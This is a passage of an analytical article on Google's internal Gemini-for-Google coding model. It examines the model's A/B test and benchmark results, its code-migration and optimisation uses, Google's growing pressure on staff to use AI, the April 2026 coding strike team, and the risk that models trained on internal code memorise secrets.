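A turn is one request from the developer and everything the agent does in response. Kini and colleagues take the fall in iterations to mean that developers had to go back and forth with the model less often. But the name "iterations per turn" suggests that the metric counts the steps the agent takes within one response. If so, the remaining steps took about 19% longer on average (0.9115 / 0.7686 ≈ 1.19), because the time per turn fell by much less than the number of steps. GfG may have mostly eliminated short steps, such as a second attempt after a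 wrong import.

### Relative changes and the meaning of survival

All of these percentages are relative to ordinary Gemini's results, which Google has not published. In an invented example, ordinary Gemini suggests 1,000 lines of code, developers accept 400 of them, and 240 of those survive, which is a survival rate of 60%.

With GfG, developers would accept about 418 lines, 4.45% more than without it, which raises the acceptance rate from 40% to 41.8%. The survival rate would rise by a relative 16.8%, from 60% to 70.1%, so about 293 of the accepted lines would survive. That is 22% more surviving code from the same number of suggested lines. The 22% doesn't depend on the invented starting values (1.0445 × 1.168 ≈ 1.22), but it assumes that Google measured both rates in lines.

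The published figures imply that ordinary Gemini's unpublished survival rate was at most 85.6% (100 / 1.168), because no survival rate can exceed 100%. So at least 14% of the code that developers accepted from it was gone by the time Google checked.

It is less clear when Google measured survival, because two accounts define it differently. The May 2026 version of the paper defines it as accepted code that is still there in the final submission. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) published the paper in October. *Googleの社内専用コーディングAI「GfG」、その全容 Geminiに社内データ1兆トークン学習させ開発 所要時間半減の業務も* (山下, 2026), an article about the May version on the Japanese news site ITmedia, defines survival as the share of AI-generated lines that remain in the codebase unmodified after 14 days. Both report a gain of 16.8%.

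These are different measures. The first stops when the developer submits the change, while the second leaves time for a colleague to rewrite a line after it has passed review. Both are unlikely to come to 16.8%, so there was probably only one measurement, and one of the descriptions is imprecise. If the 14-day description is correct, Google followed the code for longer than the experiment lasted. Two weeks is still short for code that may run for ten years, and an unchanged line can contain an undiscovered bug.

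### A control group that wanted its old model back

Developers in the control group complained that the model had become worse, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get GfG back, so they had evidently been using it before. The experiment therefore took a familiar tool away from half of the developers rather than introducing a new one to the other half. The control group had learned how to phrase requests for GfG and had seven working days to get used to its replacement. Some of the measured difference is probably due to that switch.

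The complaints also mean that the blinding was imperfect. A developer who suspects she has the worse model may give up on it sooner or reject code she would otherwise have fixed. But nobody had told developers which model they had, and they could only guess because the models behaved differently, so the complaints are also some evidence for GfG.

The workarounds could have biased the results in either direction. If some members of the control group used GfG and the researchers still counted them as controls, the true gap is larger than the published one. If the researchers removed them, the people left in the control group were those who minded the change least. Kini and colleagues don't say which they did.

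The gain in survival is the hardest result to attribute to annoyance. Annoyed developers using ordinary Gemini would likely have accepted only the suggestions that were clearly right, and that code should have survived more often. Instead, developers accepted ordinary Gemini's code less often, and the code they accepted also survived less often.

The increase in submitted changes covers only those made with the agent's help, so it does not necessarily mean that engineers submitted more changes overall. Suppose an engineer submits 20 changelists a month, eight of them with the agent. An increase of 12.5% brings the eight to nine, but if she would otherwise have written the ninth by hand, she still submits 20. Kini and colleagues do not report the total. Part of the gap may also have arisen because people in the control group disliked their model and went back to writing code themselves. Google's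 2024 study of Transform Code counted all changelists, but it compared having that feature with not having it, rather than comparing two models.

Chance is a smaller worry than these problems because the test included so many developers. Kini and colleagues describe the gains as statistically significant but give no confidence intervals. They calculated in advance how much data they would need, and seven days was enough for most of their key measures, which implies it was too short for some. They were also evaluating a model they had built. Without the absolute values, an outsider can't tell whether GfG made a good tool slightly better or a poor tool usable.

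The test also covered only one generation of models. Google had released Gemini 3 by the time the paper came out, but the team stayed with 2.5 Pro because its internal benchmark data were most complete for that version. The experiment can't show whether a stronger general model would narrow the gap by working out the monorepo's conventions in fewer attempts, or whether the same training would improve a stronger model by just as much.

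### Benchmark gains and losses

Kini and colleagues also ran both models on a range of fixed tests. They again give only ratios, GfG's score divided by Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so a value above 1 means GfG did better.

| Test | What the model has to do | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source projects | 1.05 |
| Aider Polyglot, edit blocks | Write edits as "search for this, replace with that" | 1.13 |
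| Aider Polyglot, whole file | Write out the full corrected file | 1.04 |
| Aider Polyglot, edit blocks over several turns | Keep editing after feedback | 1.01 |
| Aider Polyglot, unified diff | Write edits as a diff | 0.94 |
| LiveCodeBench, execution | Work out what a program will do | 1.01 |
| LiveCodeBench, unit tests | Handle tests of small pieces of code | 0.97 |
| Google engineering tasks (internal) | Do typical work of a Google engineer | 1.05 |
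| Google code transformations (internal) | Change Google code on request | 1.04 |
| ARC-AGI | Solve abstract puzzles | 1.04 |
| GradQA | Answer graduate-level questions | 1.03 |
| Hidden Math, hard subset | Solve difficult mathematics problems | 0.99 |
| MMMU-Pro | Reason about images and text together | 0.96 |
| IMO AnswerBench | Solve problems at the level of the mathematics olympiad | 0.94 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many fields | 0.84 |

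The results in the two internal rows are surprising. GfG gained 5% on Google's own engineering tasks, but it gained just as much on SWE-bench Verified, which is made of open-source code. If knowing the monorepo were the main benefit, one would expect a clearly larger gain on the internal tasks. These tasks may include the files the model needs, while in daily work it has to know or find them. That would fit with the larger effects in the A/B test, but the paper gives too little detail about the internal tasks to confirm it.

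On Aider, the effect of the training depended on the format of the answer. Kini and colleagues attribute the 13% gain on edit blocks to the review data, in which each comment belongs to a particular piece of code. The loss on unified diffs is odd because the model had learned from so many diffs. They suspect the format's strict rules caused the loss, since every line must start with the right character and the diff must match the surrounding code exactly.

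The team concludes that the training preserved the base model's "fundamental intelligence", and calls the drop on Humanity's Last Exam and the olympiad problems marginal. "Marginal" is too generous. A ratio of 0.84 means that for every 100 questions ordinary Gemini got right, GfG got 84. GfG did worse on four of the six tests outside coding, and although the 0.99 ratio is probably noise, 0.84 is unlikely to be. The team's check for forgetting had already shown a loss on competitive programming. GfG kept most of its general ability but became noticeably worse at some of the hardest problems. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a tool used mainly for build files and refactoring, but it would be a worse one for a general assistant.

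### Migrations, faster code and pasted code

Kini and colleagues also describe several jobs for which Google has used its specialised models. Some of the results are counts from logs, and others are estimates.

| Use | Counted | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Moving IDs from 32 to 64 bits | 39 IDs, 595 changelists, 69% of edits by the model | 50% less time |
| Moving tests from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4 | 5,359 files, over 149,000 lines, about 87% of the model's code unchanged | – |
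| ECO, which makes code more efficient | Over 6,400 changes and 25,000 lines, more than 99.5% of changes never undone | 500,000 processor cores saved per quarter |
| Smart Paste, which adapts pasted code | 45% of suggestions accepted, over 1% of all new code | – |

The GfG paper presents these as uses of a single model, but the teams behind them used different models, some much older than the one in the A/B test. No team compared its model with ordinary Gemini on the same job. Their figures show what Google's engineers could do with a specialised model and a lot of supporting software, but they don't show how much the internal training contributed.

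The first job began because Google's advertising systems were running short of ID numbers. The systems identify each user, merchant and campaign by a number, and many of these IDs were 32-bit integers, which can't go above 2,147,483,647. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, estimated that converting them all by hand would take hundreds of engineer-years. Developers had already converted one ID manually, which took about two years.

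Changing the type of a number is easy, but finding everything that depends on it is hard. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, illustrate this with an imaginary toy shop whose code checks the first bit of a toy's ID:

```
firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31)
```

This line still compiles once the ID is 64 bits long, but the 31 has to become 63. A text search will find the line but won't show what is wrong with it.

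Every night, the system followed references to an ID through the codebase, skipped places that clearly needed no change, and had the model edit the others. It discarded any edit that changed only whitespace, failed to build or broke a test. It also had the model review whether each change was necessary and dropped those it labeled unnecessary. A developer checked the remaining changes and sent them to the code's owners.

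Three developers did all 39 migrations in twelve months. Of the 595 changelists, the model wrote 214 without human edits, the developers revised its draft in 229, and they wrote 152 themselves. The 69% in the table is the model's share of all the characters changed, and two large IDs account for half of those characters. Nikolov and colleagues give a higher figure for the ID migration, with AI alone writing 80% of the code modifications, and add that in most cases a human had to revert some of the model's changes. The GfG paper repeats the 80% figure. The 69% is safer because Ziftci and colleagues publish the size of each migration and explain how they divided the edits between model and human.

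The halving of time is much less certain. The three developers estimated it by comparing the work with earlier manual migrations. Nobody tracked their hours, there was no control group, and the developers had helped to shape the system with their feedback. One detail suggests that training data made a difference. The model's training data included little code in Dart, a language that Google uses for apps, and the developers had to do more of the editing themselves for IDs that appeared in a lot of Dart code.

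The JUnit figures are more reliable, because they count files, lines and unchanged code. JUnit is an open-source tool for testing Java programs, and several Google teams had many tests written for an outdated version. The job took three months and could have gone faster, but the team limited how many changes it sent out each week because reviewers couldn't keep up. A general model would also have learned both versions of JUnit from public code, so internal training probably matters less than usual for this job. For a third migration, between two Java libraries that handle dates and times, Nikolov and colleagues report an 89% saving in time on small groups of files. Technical leads estimated the saving on a sample of changes, and the team extrapolated from that sample.

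ECO searches for code that wastes processing time. As Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *ECO*, describe it, the system collects wasteful patterns that engineers removed in the past, uses measurements from Google's data centres to find functions that consume a lot of computing, and picks out those that resemble a known pattern. A fine-tuned Gemini model then writes the repair. In one of their examples, a program copies a whole record from a table just to read it, and the repair makes it read the record in place:

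```
-Loc value = map.at(key);
+const Loc& value = map.at(key);
```

The change adds only a few characters. ECO's changes affect about four lines on average, and each goes through automated tests, a second look by the model and a human review. If fewer than 0.5% of 6,400 changes had to be undone, that is fewer than 32.

The hardware savings are harder to determine. Google's profiler tracks how processor use shifts as a change reaches more running programs, so the estimate draws on measurements. But Lin and colleagues describe the savings as equivalent to "several hundred thousand" cores, apparently in total, while the GfG paper gives 500,000 cores per quarter, and neither paper explains the difference.

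ECO also shows that a model can be useful even when an expert would improve the code more. On three small test programs, an expert's changes made the code run 3.59, 1.22 and 1.82 times as fast. With the simplest prompt, the model's median speedups were 1.01, 1.05 and 1.22. Lin and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the model can work through far more code than any group of experts. They ran these tests with Gemini Pro 1.0, which is much older than the model in the A/B test, and have since moved ECO to newer models.

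Google's developers paste code four times as often as they type it, and then usually have to rename a variable or fix an import. The Smart Paste tool suggests these edits. In *Smart Paste*, Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues (2025) started with a small Gemini model already trained on Google's code. They trained it further on more than seven million pastes and what developers did straight afterwards, which the company's editor had logged keystroke by keystroke. In 28% of pastes, developers made no edits nearby. The team had to include these pastes too, because the first versions of the model suggested changes far too often.

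An accepted suggestion changes 22 characters on average. The GfG paper counts this as 22 saved keystrokes, but the two numbers can differ because a developer can delete a whole word with one key combination. Of the characters that Smart Paste adds, 58% are still there half an hour later, compared with 54% for ordinary code completion. This is a third definition of "survival", much weaker than the two used in the A/B test.

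Nguyen and colleagues also show that acceptance rates need careful interpretation, because they can change with the interface or developers' habits. Their first version removed a suggestion as soon as the developer moved the cursor. When they kept it on the screen for at least two seconds, acceptance rose by 30.4%. Acceptance also rose over the following months without any change to the model, as developers learned to accept imperfect suggestions and fix them. The 4.5% in the A/B test is small by comparison, but both groups in that test used the same editors at the same time.

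### Training compared with retrieval

Google did not test GfG against retrieval, in which a program searches the private code on behalf of an ordinary model. Finkler, Manotas and colleagues (2026) compared retrieval with fine-tuning at IBM, using two private company repositories, in *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*. Their task was code completion, which is narrower than the agent work in Google's test. A completion tool has to answer at once, usually after a single search, while an agent can search again if it first looks in the wrong place.

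Searching again takes another step, though. An ordinary model with good search may well produce the same code as GfG, but later and after more failed builds. If so, much of the benefit of training is in speed and computing costs, and the drop in iterations would be the most relevant result of the A/B test. This would also explain why the case for training is strongest for small, fast tools. Smart Paste shows its suggestion about a third of a second after the paste and reads at most 4,096 tokens, so it has little time to search and little room for the results. Nguyen and colleagues tried existing models first and found them too unreliable for a feature that fast.

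Training can also improve the search. ECO finds code that resembles a known wasteful pattern by turning each function into a list of numbers and looking for similar lists. Lin and colleagues tested this on 1,803 functions, using a score from 0 to 1 that rises when relevant functions appear near the top of the results. A general text model scored 0.03. After further training on 25 million examples of similar functions and code changes, it scored 0.19. Re-sorting the results by the form of the code raised the general model's score to 0.16 and the trained model's to 0.20, so re-sorting closed most of the gap without further training, at least on this small test.

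Writing down the missing knowledge is cheaper than either option. Google Research's *Software engineering* page lists a study of 12 Google developers who use files of rules to tell general models about the organisation's conventions. Such a file can specify which library to use for exchange rates, but someone has to write and update it, and it can hold only a small fraction of what is in a trillion tokens.

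Nikolov and colleagues were already cautious about custom models in January 2025, writing that a company has to keep weighing the cost of building them against what it could do with ordinary ones. In their migrations, they used fine-tuned models to write the edits and repair failed builds, and conventional software for much of the remaining work.

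## June 2025 to April 2026: AI use goes from encouraged to required

Training Gemini on internal data is useful only if engineers use the model. While Kini and colleagues were building and testing Gemini for Google, the company was pressing its staff to use AI more. It began with courses and advice, and by early 2026 some managers were counting AI use in performance reviews. The evidence for this pressure is weaker than the evidence for the training, which comes from a paper by Google's own engineers. Most of the evidence for the pressure comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously, along with a few leaked documents and short statements from Google. Other outlets' summaries of the most important articles don't always agree.

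Sergey Brin had already asked for more AI use in February 2025, in a memo to the team that builds Gemini. He wanted its members to become the world's "most efficient coders and A.I. scientists" by using Google's own AI, according to the technology site 9to5Google, citing a New York Times report. The memo set a goal but did not yet require them to use AI for particular tasks.

### Courses, guidance and a company meeting

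In May 2025, employees in Google's AI and Infrastructure unit, which works on data centres and chips, started a programme called Project EAT to help colleagues adopt AI products and to standardise their use across the unit. Business Insider's *Inside Google's 'Project EAT,' its plan to supercharge staff with AI* draws on internal documents, including a mission statement that describes a future "AI-powered workplace" with higher productivity and a better work-life balance. A Google spokesperson told the outlet that the project had begun as a grassroots initiative.

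Google's internal learning platform, Grow, had offered courses on building products, 3D printing, personal finance and solving a Rubik's cube. CNBC's *Google overhauls internal learning platform to focus on AI, 'business priorities'* (2025) reported in June that the company had replaced these mostly with AI courses, to teach employees to use AI tools in their daily work.

On 30 June, Google emailed guidance on AI to all of its software engineers. 9to5Google's *Google issues company-wide AI coding guidance to software engineers* relied on one unnamed source for the contents, and Google confirmed in a statement that it had sent the document. A group of Google engineers wrote the guidance, based on what had worked at the company. It covered coding with AI, what current models could and could not do, and how technical leads and managers could bring AI into their teams. Google also used it to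 ask engineers to keep up their standards in code review, security and maintenance.

The guidance went to every software engineer at Google. 9to5Google described an "expectation" that everyone would use AI to become more productive, while Google's statement more softly called the document "recommendations and best practices" that would help engineers get the most out of AI. Nothing in either account suggests that engineers would face consequences for ignoring the guidance.

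Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering, emailed software engineers in June and asked them to use AI to improve their coding, according to a Business Insider report summarised in *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More* (Shibu, 2025). This may have been the same email or a separate one.

Executives raised the theme again at a company-wide meeting in July. CNBC obtained an audio recording, and Slashdot's *Google Execs Say Employees Have To 'Be More AI-Savvy'* reproduces much of CNBC's report. Sundar Pichai told employees that companies usually respond to a period of extraordinary investment by hiring many people. This time, he said, Google had to "accomplish more" by using AI to raise productivity, because its competitors would do the same.

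Brian Saluzzo, who ran the teams that build the technical foundations of Google's main products, then described an internal site, "AI Savvy Google", with courses and toolkits, some for particular product areas. He said Google's engineering education team had worked with DeepMind on a training course called "Building with Gemini", which the company would soon promote. He also said that half of Cider's users had been using it every week since May. The Cider editor was not new, so he was probably talking about new AI features in it, although CNBC took Cider itself for a new AI tool. Saluzzo expected the company's AI tools to become "a pretty integral part" of most software engineers' work.

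Shibu gives a stricter account of the meeting, writing that Pichai told employees they must use AI daily for Google to move forward. The remarks Slashdot reproduces from the recording are about productivity, frugality and competition and don't mention daily use. The daily requirement therefore rests on a paraphrase, so dating a company-wide rule from this meeting would be risky.

### AI use enters performance reviews

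By August 2025, several employees had told Business Insider that their managers were asking them to demonstrate how they used AI. The employees expected these demonstrations to count in their performance reviews. One sales employee said that reviews still depended mostly on sales numbers, but that Google rewarded people who used AI to develop new ways of working that colleagues could adopt. A Google spokesperson, however, said that the company encouraged employees to use AI but was not considering AI use in performance reviews.

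That had changed by February 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had started considering AI use in software engineers' reviews that year. Slashdot's summary of the report, *Tech Firms Aren't Just Encouraging Their Workers To Use AI* (2026), refers to "some software engineer reviews", while Barth's summary, *Google, Meta, Amazon* (2026), leaves out "some". The narrower version is more likely to be right, because People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*, an account of a Business Insider article from the same month, also refers to "some engineering roles". It adds that Google had formally written AI use into the job requirements of certain software engineers.

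Google's reply to that Business Insider article is the best evidence of the change because it doesn't depend on anonymous employees. A spokesperson said managers in technical and non-technical parts of the company could choose whether to evaluate employees on their use of AI. Six months earlier, the company had said it was not considering AI use in reviews.

Managers may count AI use but don't have to, so two engineers with the same job title could face different expectations, and an engineer who changed teams might find that AI use had counted for a lot on the old team but didn't matter on the new one. The spokesperson also didn't specify what managers should look for. One might consider how often an engineer opens the tool, and another might consider what she built with it.

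In spring 2026, Business Insider reported that some staff had specific AI goals tied to their reviews. These goals included using AI to write code, according to Particle.news' *Google's AI Tool Divide Exposes Tensions as Leaders Reject Lag Claim*. An employee with such a goal knows in advance what her manager will look at, but she has less room to decide that a particular job is quicker by hand.

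Whether employees could meet such a goal also depended on access to the tools. In *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding*, an April 2026 Bloomberg article in The Star, a former employee confirmed that AI use counted in reviews. The same person said that engineers who tried to use the internal coding tools often ran into capacity limits because different parts of Google were competing for computing power. If this was common, Google was judging some engineers on their use of tools that were not always available. However, this is one person's account, and it does not show how often people had to wait.

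Business Insider's *A new fault line has emerged inside Google* reported that Google allowed most employees to use only its internal Gemini tools, even as it pressed more of them to adopt AI. Engineers who were expected to write code with AI therefore usually had to use Gemini.

Google was following much of its industry. Barth writes that Meta had also changed its review system to account for AI use and was tracking how many lines of code engineers wrote with AI. According to Slashdot, managers at Amazon Web Services could see each engineer's use of AI tools on dashboards and considered it when deciding on promotions. Barth sees a likely reason for these policies in a survey of more than 3,200 business and IT leaders by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that fewer than 60% of employees with access to AI tools used them in their daily work.

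Barth also reports a warning from US employment lawyers that reviews based on AI use could put older workers or other protected groups at a disadvantage, even if no one intends it. The lawyers advise employers to check their measures for such effects. Their warning is to employers in general, and Barth doesn't report a complaint against Google.

### Non-technical staff and weekly quotas

In late February 2026, Business Insider reported that the expectation that employees use AI had spread beyond engineering. By People Matters' count, each part of the story came from only a few people. Four staff members familiar with the discussions said managers had recently told some non-technical employees to make AI part of their daily work. Suggested uses included drafting strategy documents, analysing sales calls and working out what customers wanted.

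Two non-technical workers said their managers told them AI use would count in Googler Reviews and Development (GRAD), Google's performance review process. Some teams were also adding an expectation of AI use to employees' formal role profiles. One employee said Google expected senior staff to show a deeper command of AI than junior staff.

The accounts of quotas come from two employees in sales roles, who said that they had to use internal AI systems that record calls and take notes automatically, and that some people had informal weekly quotas for using them. A quota is easy to set for a tool like this because each call is either recorded or not. It would be much harder to set one for an engineer's use of a coding agent, since one request might take ten seconds and the next an hour.

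The claims became stronger as other outlets retold them. Particle.news' *Big Tech Starts Scoring Staff on AI Use* keeps the weekly quotas but drops the word "informal", which makes them sound like company policy. Shopifreaks' *Google mandates AI use for non-technical staff* (2026) turns what managers told some employees into a company mandate for all non-technical staff. Employees on a few teams can show that their own managers set such expectations, but not how widespread the practice was. People Matters doesn't give the size of the quotas or any penalty for missing one. Google's reply about managers' discretion is consistent with rules that varied from team to team.

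### The strike team of April 2026

On Monday 20 April 2026, The Information published the report with which this history began. It mainly covered Google's creation of a "strike team" of researchers and engineers to improve its coding models, but it also described several requirements for staff. The sourcing for these claims varies a good deal. Two summaries, McNamee's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* and Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic Closes In* (2026), are particularly careful about it. The table combines their source counts with the memo's wording as other outlets quoted it.

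| Claim | Whom it concerned | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Borgeaud leads a strike team | Researchers and engineers on the team | Three anonymous sources |
| Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu are directly involved in it | The two executives | One anonymous source |
| Engineers must use internal agents for complex, multi-step tasks | Every Gemini engineer | Quoted memo by Brin |
| A leaderboard tracks the use of Jetski | Teams or individual employees, depending on the account | Two anonymous sources |
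| Engineers must attend AI training | Engineers on some teams outside DeepMind | Anonymous sources, number unclear |

Borgeaud is a research engineer at DeepMind who previously led the pretraining of its models. His team was to work on long programming tasks, such as writing a new piece of software from scratch. These tasks require a model to read many files and work out what the user wants. The Information reported the team's existence, and a former Google employee also told Bloomberg about it. Another person told Bloomberg that John Jumper, who shared a 2024 Nobel Prize with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was also working on AI coding. The Information later described the strike team as originally a short-term group.

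Kavukcuoglu is DeepMind's chief technology officer and, as Google's chief AI architect, is responsible for bringing generative AI into the company's products. TechRadar's *We must urgently bridge the gap* quotes The Information's view that his and Brin's direct involvement showed the team's "importance to Google's top leadership". Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) lists both men among the team's contributors, but the single source behind this claim doesn't establish whether they were members of the team or only directly involved in it.

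The immediate reason for the team was competition with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Researchers at DeepMind thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than Gemini. Two of The Information's sources said the recent release of a new Anthropic model had partly prompted Google to act, according to GMT8 Press' *Google forms dedicated team to enhance code for large models* (2026). The researchers' opinion carries some weight because it went against their own employer's product, but it was reported through anonymous sources, and the summaries include no test results to support it.

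Press coverage often illustrated the gap with two publicly stated percentages. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had said in January that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was written with AI. Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, had put Google's share at about 50% in February. Wallstreetcn says this difference directly triggered the creation of the strike team, but that goes beyond what The Information's sources reportedly said. The two companies may also have counted differently, and Google has a much older codebase and far more engineers to move to AI coding.

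Brin also addressed hundreds of employees at a town hall in April and urged DeepMind to move faster, according to Cai's August Reuters report, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Cai's account relies on one anonymous source.

### Whom Brin's memo covered

In his memo to DeepMind employees, Brin wrote that "we must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", meaning the ability of Google's models to carry out long tasks as agents. He also wrote that the models must become the "primary developers" of code. He saw this as a step towards AI that can improve itself.

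The memo's sentence about employees is blunter. The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic* quotes it: "every Gemini engineer must be forced to use internal agents for complex, multistep tasks." This requirement covers only engineers who work on Gemini, although the memo went to DeepMind employees more widely, and DeepMind also does research that has little to do with Gemini. It applies only to complex tasks with several steps, and using an AI tool other than Google's internal agents would not have met it.

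Suppose a Gemini engineer has to reorganise a program that prepares training data, which involves a dozen files and several test runs. Under Brin's instruction, she should use an agent. She can still correct a misspelt variable name by hand. Many tasks fall between these two, and it is unclear from the quoted sentence who decides whether a task is complex enough to require an agent.

The condition about internal agents may have mattered most to engineers who already used AI heavily. Three former employees told Bloomberg that some DeepMind teams, including teams working on Gemini, used Claude Code. For those teams, the instruction could have meant moving work from a competitor's agent to Google's own, though the quoted sentence didn't require them to stop using Claude altogether.

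Brin's phrase "must be forced" implies that somebody else, presumably their managers, would have to make engineers use agents. That suggests he expected some resistance or had already met it. Bloomberg's sources likewise described some engineers who were struggling to adopt AI coding at all. The quoted passages set no deadline or penalty, and none of the press accounts describes how managers enforced the instruction. The coverage is good evidence of what Brin demanded, but much weaker evidence of what changed in engineers' daily work.

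Some summaries made the instruction sound broader than it was. heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* reports that Brin urged "employees" to use internal agents for multi-step tasks, but omits the restriction to Gemini engineers. Android Authority mentions "usage requirements for certain tasks" without identifying who had to meet them. Someone reading only these accounts could easily conclude that Brin had given an order to the whole company.

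### The Jetski leaderboard and compulsory training

The Information wrote that Google was tracking the use of Jetski with a leaderboard, much as Meta did with its own tools. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* also describes Jetski, so The Information isn't the only source for the tool's existence. Outlets that retold The Information's report describe the leaderboard differently. heise online mentions only that there was one, The Decoder writes that Google ranked teams, and Wallstreetcn writes that the leaderboard tracked employees' use. Android Authority writes that Google wanted to find out which employees were using Jetski most aggressively.

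These accounts may describe the same system. To rank teams, Google has to add up the use of the people in them, so it could collect data on individuals and still display only team totals. The difference matters to engineers because a ranking of individuals would show everybody who uses Jetski least, while in a ranking of teams a heavy user can make up for a colleague who never opens it. The Decoder makes the more specific claim about the ranking itself, which is a reason to prefer its version, but without the wording of the original report it remains uncertain whether the board ranked individuals.

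It is also unclear what the leaderboard counted. Meta counted tokens, and The Decoder calls Google's system similar, but Google could have counted requests, days of use or accepted lines of code instead. A team's rank could differ depending on what was counted.

There is also no good evidence that a low place on the leaderboard hurt anybody's performance review. Wallstreetcn discusses the leaderboard under a heading about performance reviews, but the text under that heading doesn't connect the two. Google had data on the use of its tools, and some managers counted AI use when they assessed their staff. A manager could have consulted the leaderboard for that purpose, but this is an inference from separate reports, and no source describes it.

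The compulsory training applied to engineers on some teams outside DeepMind. Android Authority shortens this to "mandatory training sessions", which again sounds like a rule for everyone. The summaries don't include the teams' names or the sessions' content or length. Google had been preparing suitable courses since at least the previous summer, when Saluzzo presented "AI Savvy Google" and "Building with Gemini", but it is unknown whether the compulsory sessions used this material.

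No published account describes a single rule on AI use for all of Google's employees. The engineer who fixed the prices on the travel page, for example, doesn't work on Gemini, so Brin's instruction about agents did not apply to her. She may have had to attend AI training, if her team required it. Her manager could choose whether to count her AI use in her next review. A colleague in sales might have had a weekly quota for recording calls, while someone on another sales team had none.

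Google answered The Information's report with a short statement that didn't mention Brin's memo, the leaderboard or the training. MT Newswires' *Google Assembles Strike Team to Boost AI Coding Models* (2026) has the fullest version. A spokesperson wrote of "tremendous adoption of our internal coding tools such as Antigravity and others" and said that their use had been "turbocharging" the development of models and AI tools. The statement ended with "More to come."

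It didn't mention Jetski by name either. Google released Antigravity, its coding-agent platform, to the public in 2025 after paying $2.4 billion for talent and technology from the startup Windsurf. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Kavukcuoglu was working with Google's main engineering team to combine the company's internal AI coding tools under Antigravity in the coming weeks. Saluzzo, who had urged employees to become more "AI-savvy" the summer before, had recently left the company.

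## April 2026: Why models trained on internal code stay inside Google, and what they are for

The Information also reported in April that Google could not release the models it had trained on its own code. According to McNamee, Google has to train a model on that code if the model is to write code for Google's own use, and the model can then help improve others that Google can release.

Outlets that retold the report give different reasons for the restriction. The Decoder connects it with how little Google's codebase resembles public code. That is a weak reason on its own, because an unusual codebase would at most make a model less useful to outsiders, and Gemini for Google (GfG) did about as well as ordinary Gemini on most public coding benchmarks. heise online writes that the models contain trade secrets, which are a real obstacle. Neither outlet explains how a secret would get from the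 training data into an answer, but memorisation is the likely way.

### What a model can give away

A model has memorised a piece of text from its training data if some prompt can make it reproduce that text. *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing* (2026) summarises work by Yang and colleagues, who discuss three dangers of memorisation in code models: the model may repeat somebody's intellectual property, a security flaw, or sensitive information. At Google, those might be a formula for ranking advertisements, a login page with a missing check, and a password typed into a test file.

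GfG's training data also include design documents and traces showing which Google services call which others. An attacker might find either more useful than the code itself.

Memorisation is also part of what makes GfG useful. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) contrasts it with generalisation, in which a model writes something new from patterns it has learned, and cites research suggesting that models may need to memorise to generalise well. The engineer who fixed the travel page's prices avoids a failed build because the model suggests the path `//travel/rates:rates_client`, which it has memorised. An outsider who saw the same suggestion would learn that the library exists and where Google keeps it.

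A filter could compare each of the model's answers with the monorepo and block exact copies, but the model could still describe a secret design in different words.

### How much code models memorise

It is harder to measure memorisation than it looks. If a model writes a ten-line function that matches one in its training data, it may have memorised the function, or the function may be so ordinary that any good model would write it the same way. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) separates the two by comparing the model with a reference model. Let x be the real function, x<sub>T</sub> the version written by the model under test and x<sub>R</sub> the version written by the reference model. The function counts as memorised only if

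sim(x, x<sub>T</sub>) ≥ τ and sim(x, x<sub>R</sub>) < τ

where sim measures how similar two texts are and τ is a threshold for a near-verbatim match. On some of the data, the reference model also matched many functions, so similarity alone would have overstated the problem. A smaller model trained on identical data, OLMo-3-7B with seven billion parameters, memorised up to 50% less by this measure. Gemini Pro is probably much larger than that, which suggests that GfG remembers more.

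*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) examined what code models memorise. The models had memorised software licences, probably because the same licence appears at the top of so many files, as well as documentation, data structures and even unique snippets. The amount varied considerably between models. Models are most likely to memorise frequent text, much of which is harmless, such as the import of a common library. They are less likely to memorise rare snippets, though these are more likely to be secrets.

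*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models may memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. If even the lowest figure applied to GfG's trillion tokens, the model would have memorised a billion tokens, or about 100 million lines at ten tokens a line. This is only an illustration, since the estimates come from other models and other text. More importantly for a decision about release, the paper also notes that while extracting training text from a model is evidence of memorisation, failing to extract any does not prove that the model has memorised nothing. Google could therefore test GfG for months without extracting any code and still not know what millions of users might extract.

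One possible defence is differential privacy, which *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* tests on code models. It adds noise during training to limit how much the model can learn from any single example. But many of Google's secrets are spread across many examples. The name of an internal system may appear in thousands of files, and limiting what the model learns from each file does little to hide what they have in common. A limit strict enough to hide such names would also remove the knowledge Google trained the model to learn.

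Kini and colleagues report no test of memorisation in GfG, and outsiders have no access to the model.

### Three routes to a better public model

TechRadar quotes The Information as writing that the internal tools "could theoretically help create better models that could then see a public release." McNamee and The Decoder leave out "theoretically". The word is warranted because, for each way this might happen, the evidence does not show an effect on the public model.

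The most direct way is speed, because if GfG helps the engineers who build Gemini, Google can release the next Gemini sooner or try more ideas before it does. A Google spokesperson claimed as much in April in the statement about "turbocharging", but gave no figures. The 2025 experiment shows that GfG was more useful than ordinary Gemini to Google's developers as a group. Its published results don't separate out those who work on Gemini, and an agent that fixes code in fewer steps may help them less if they spend much of their time waiting for training runs.

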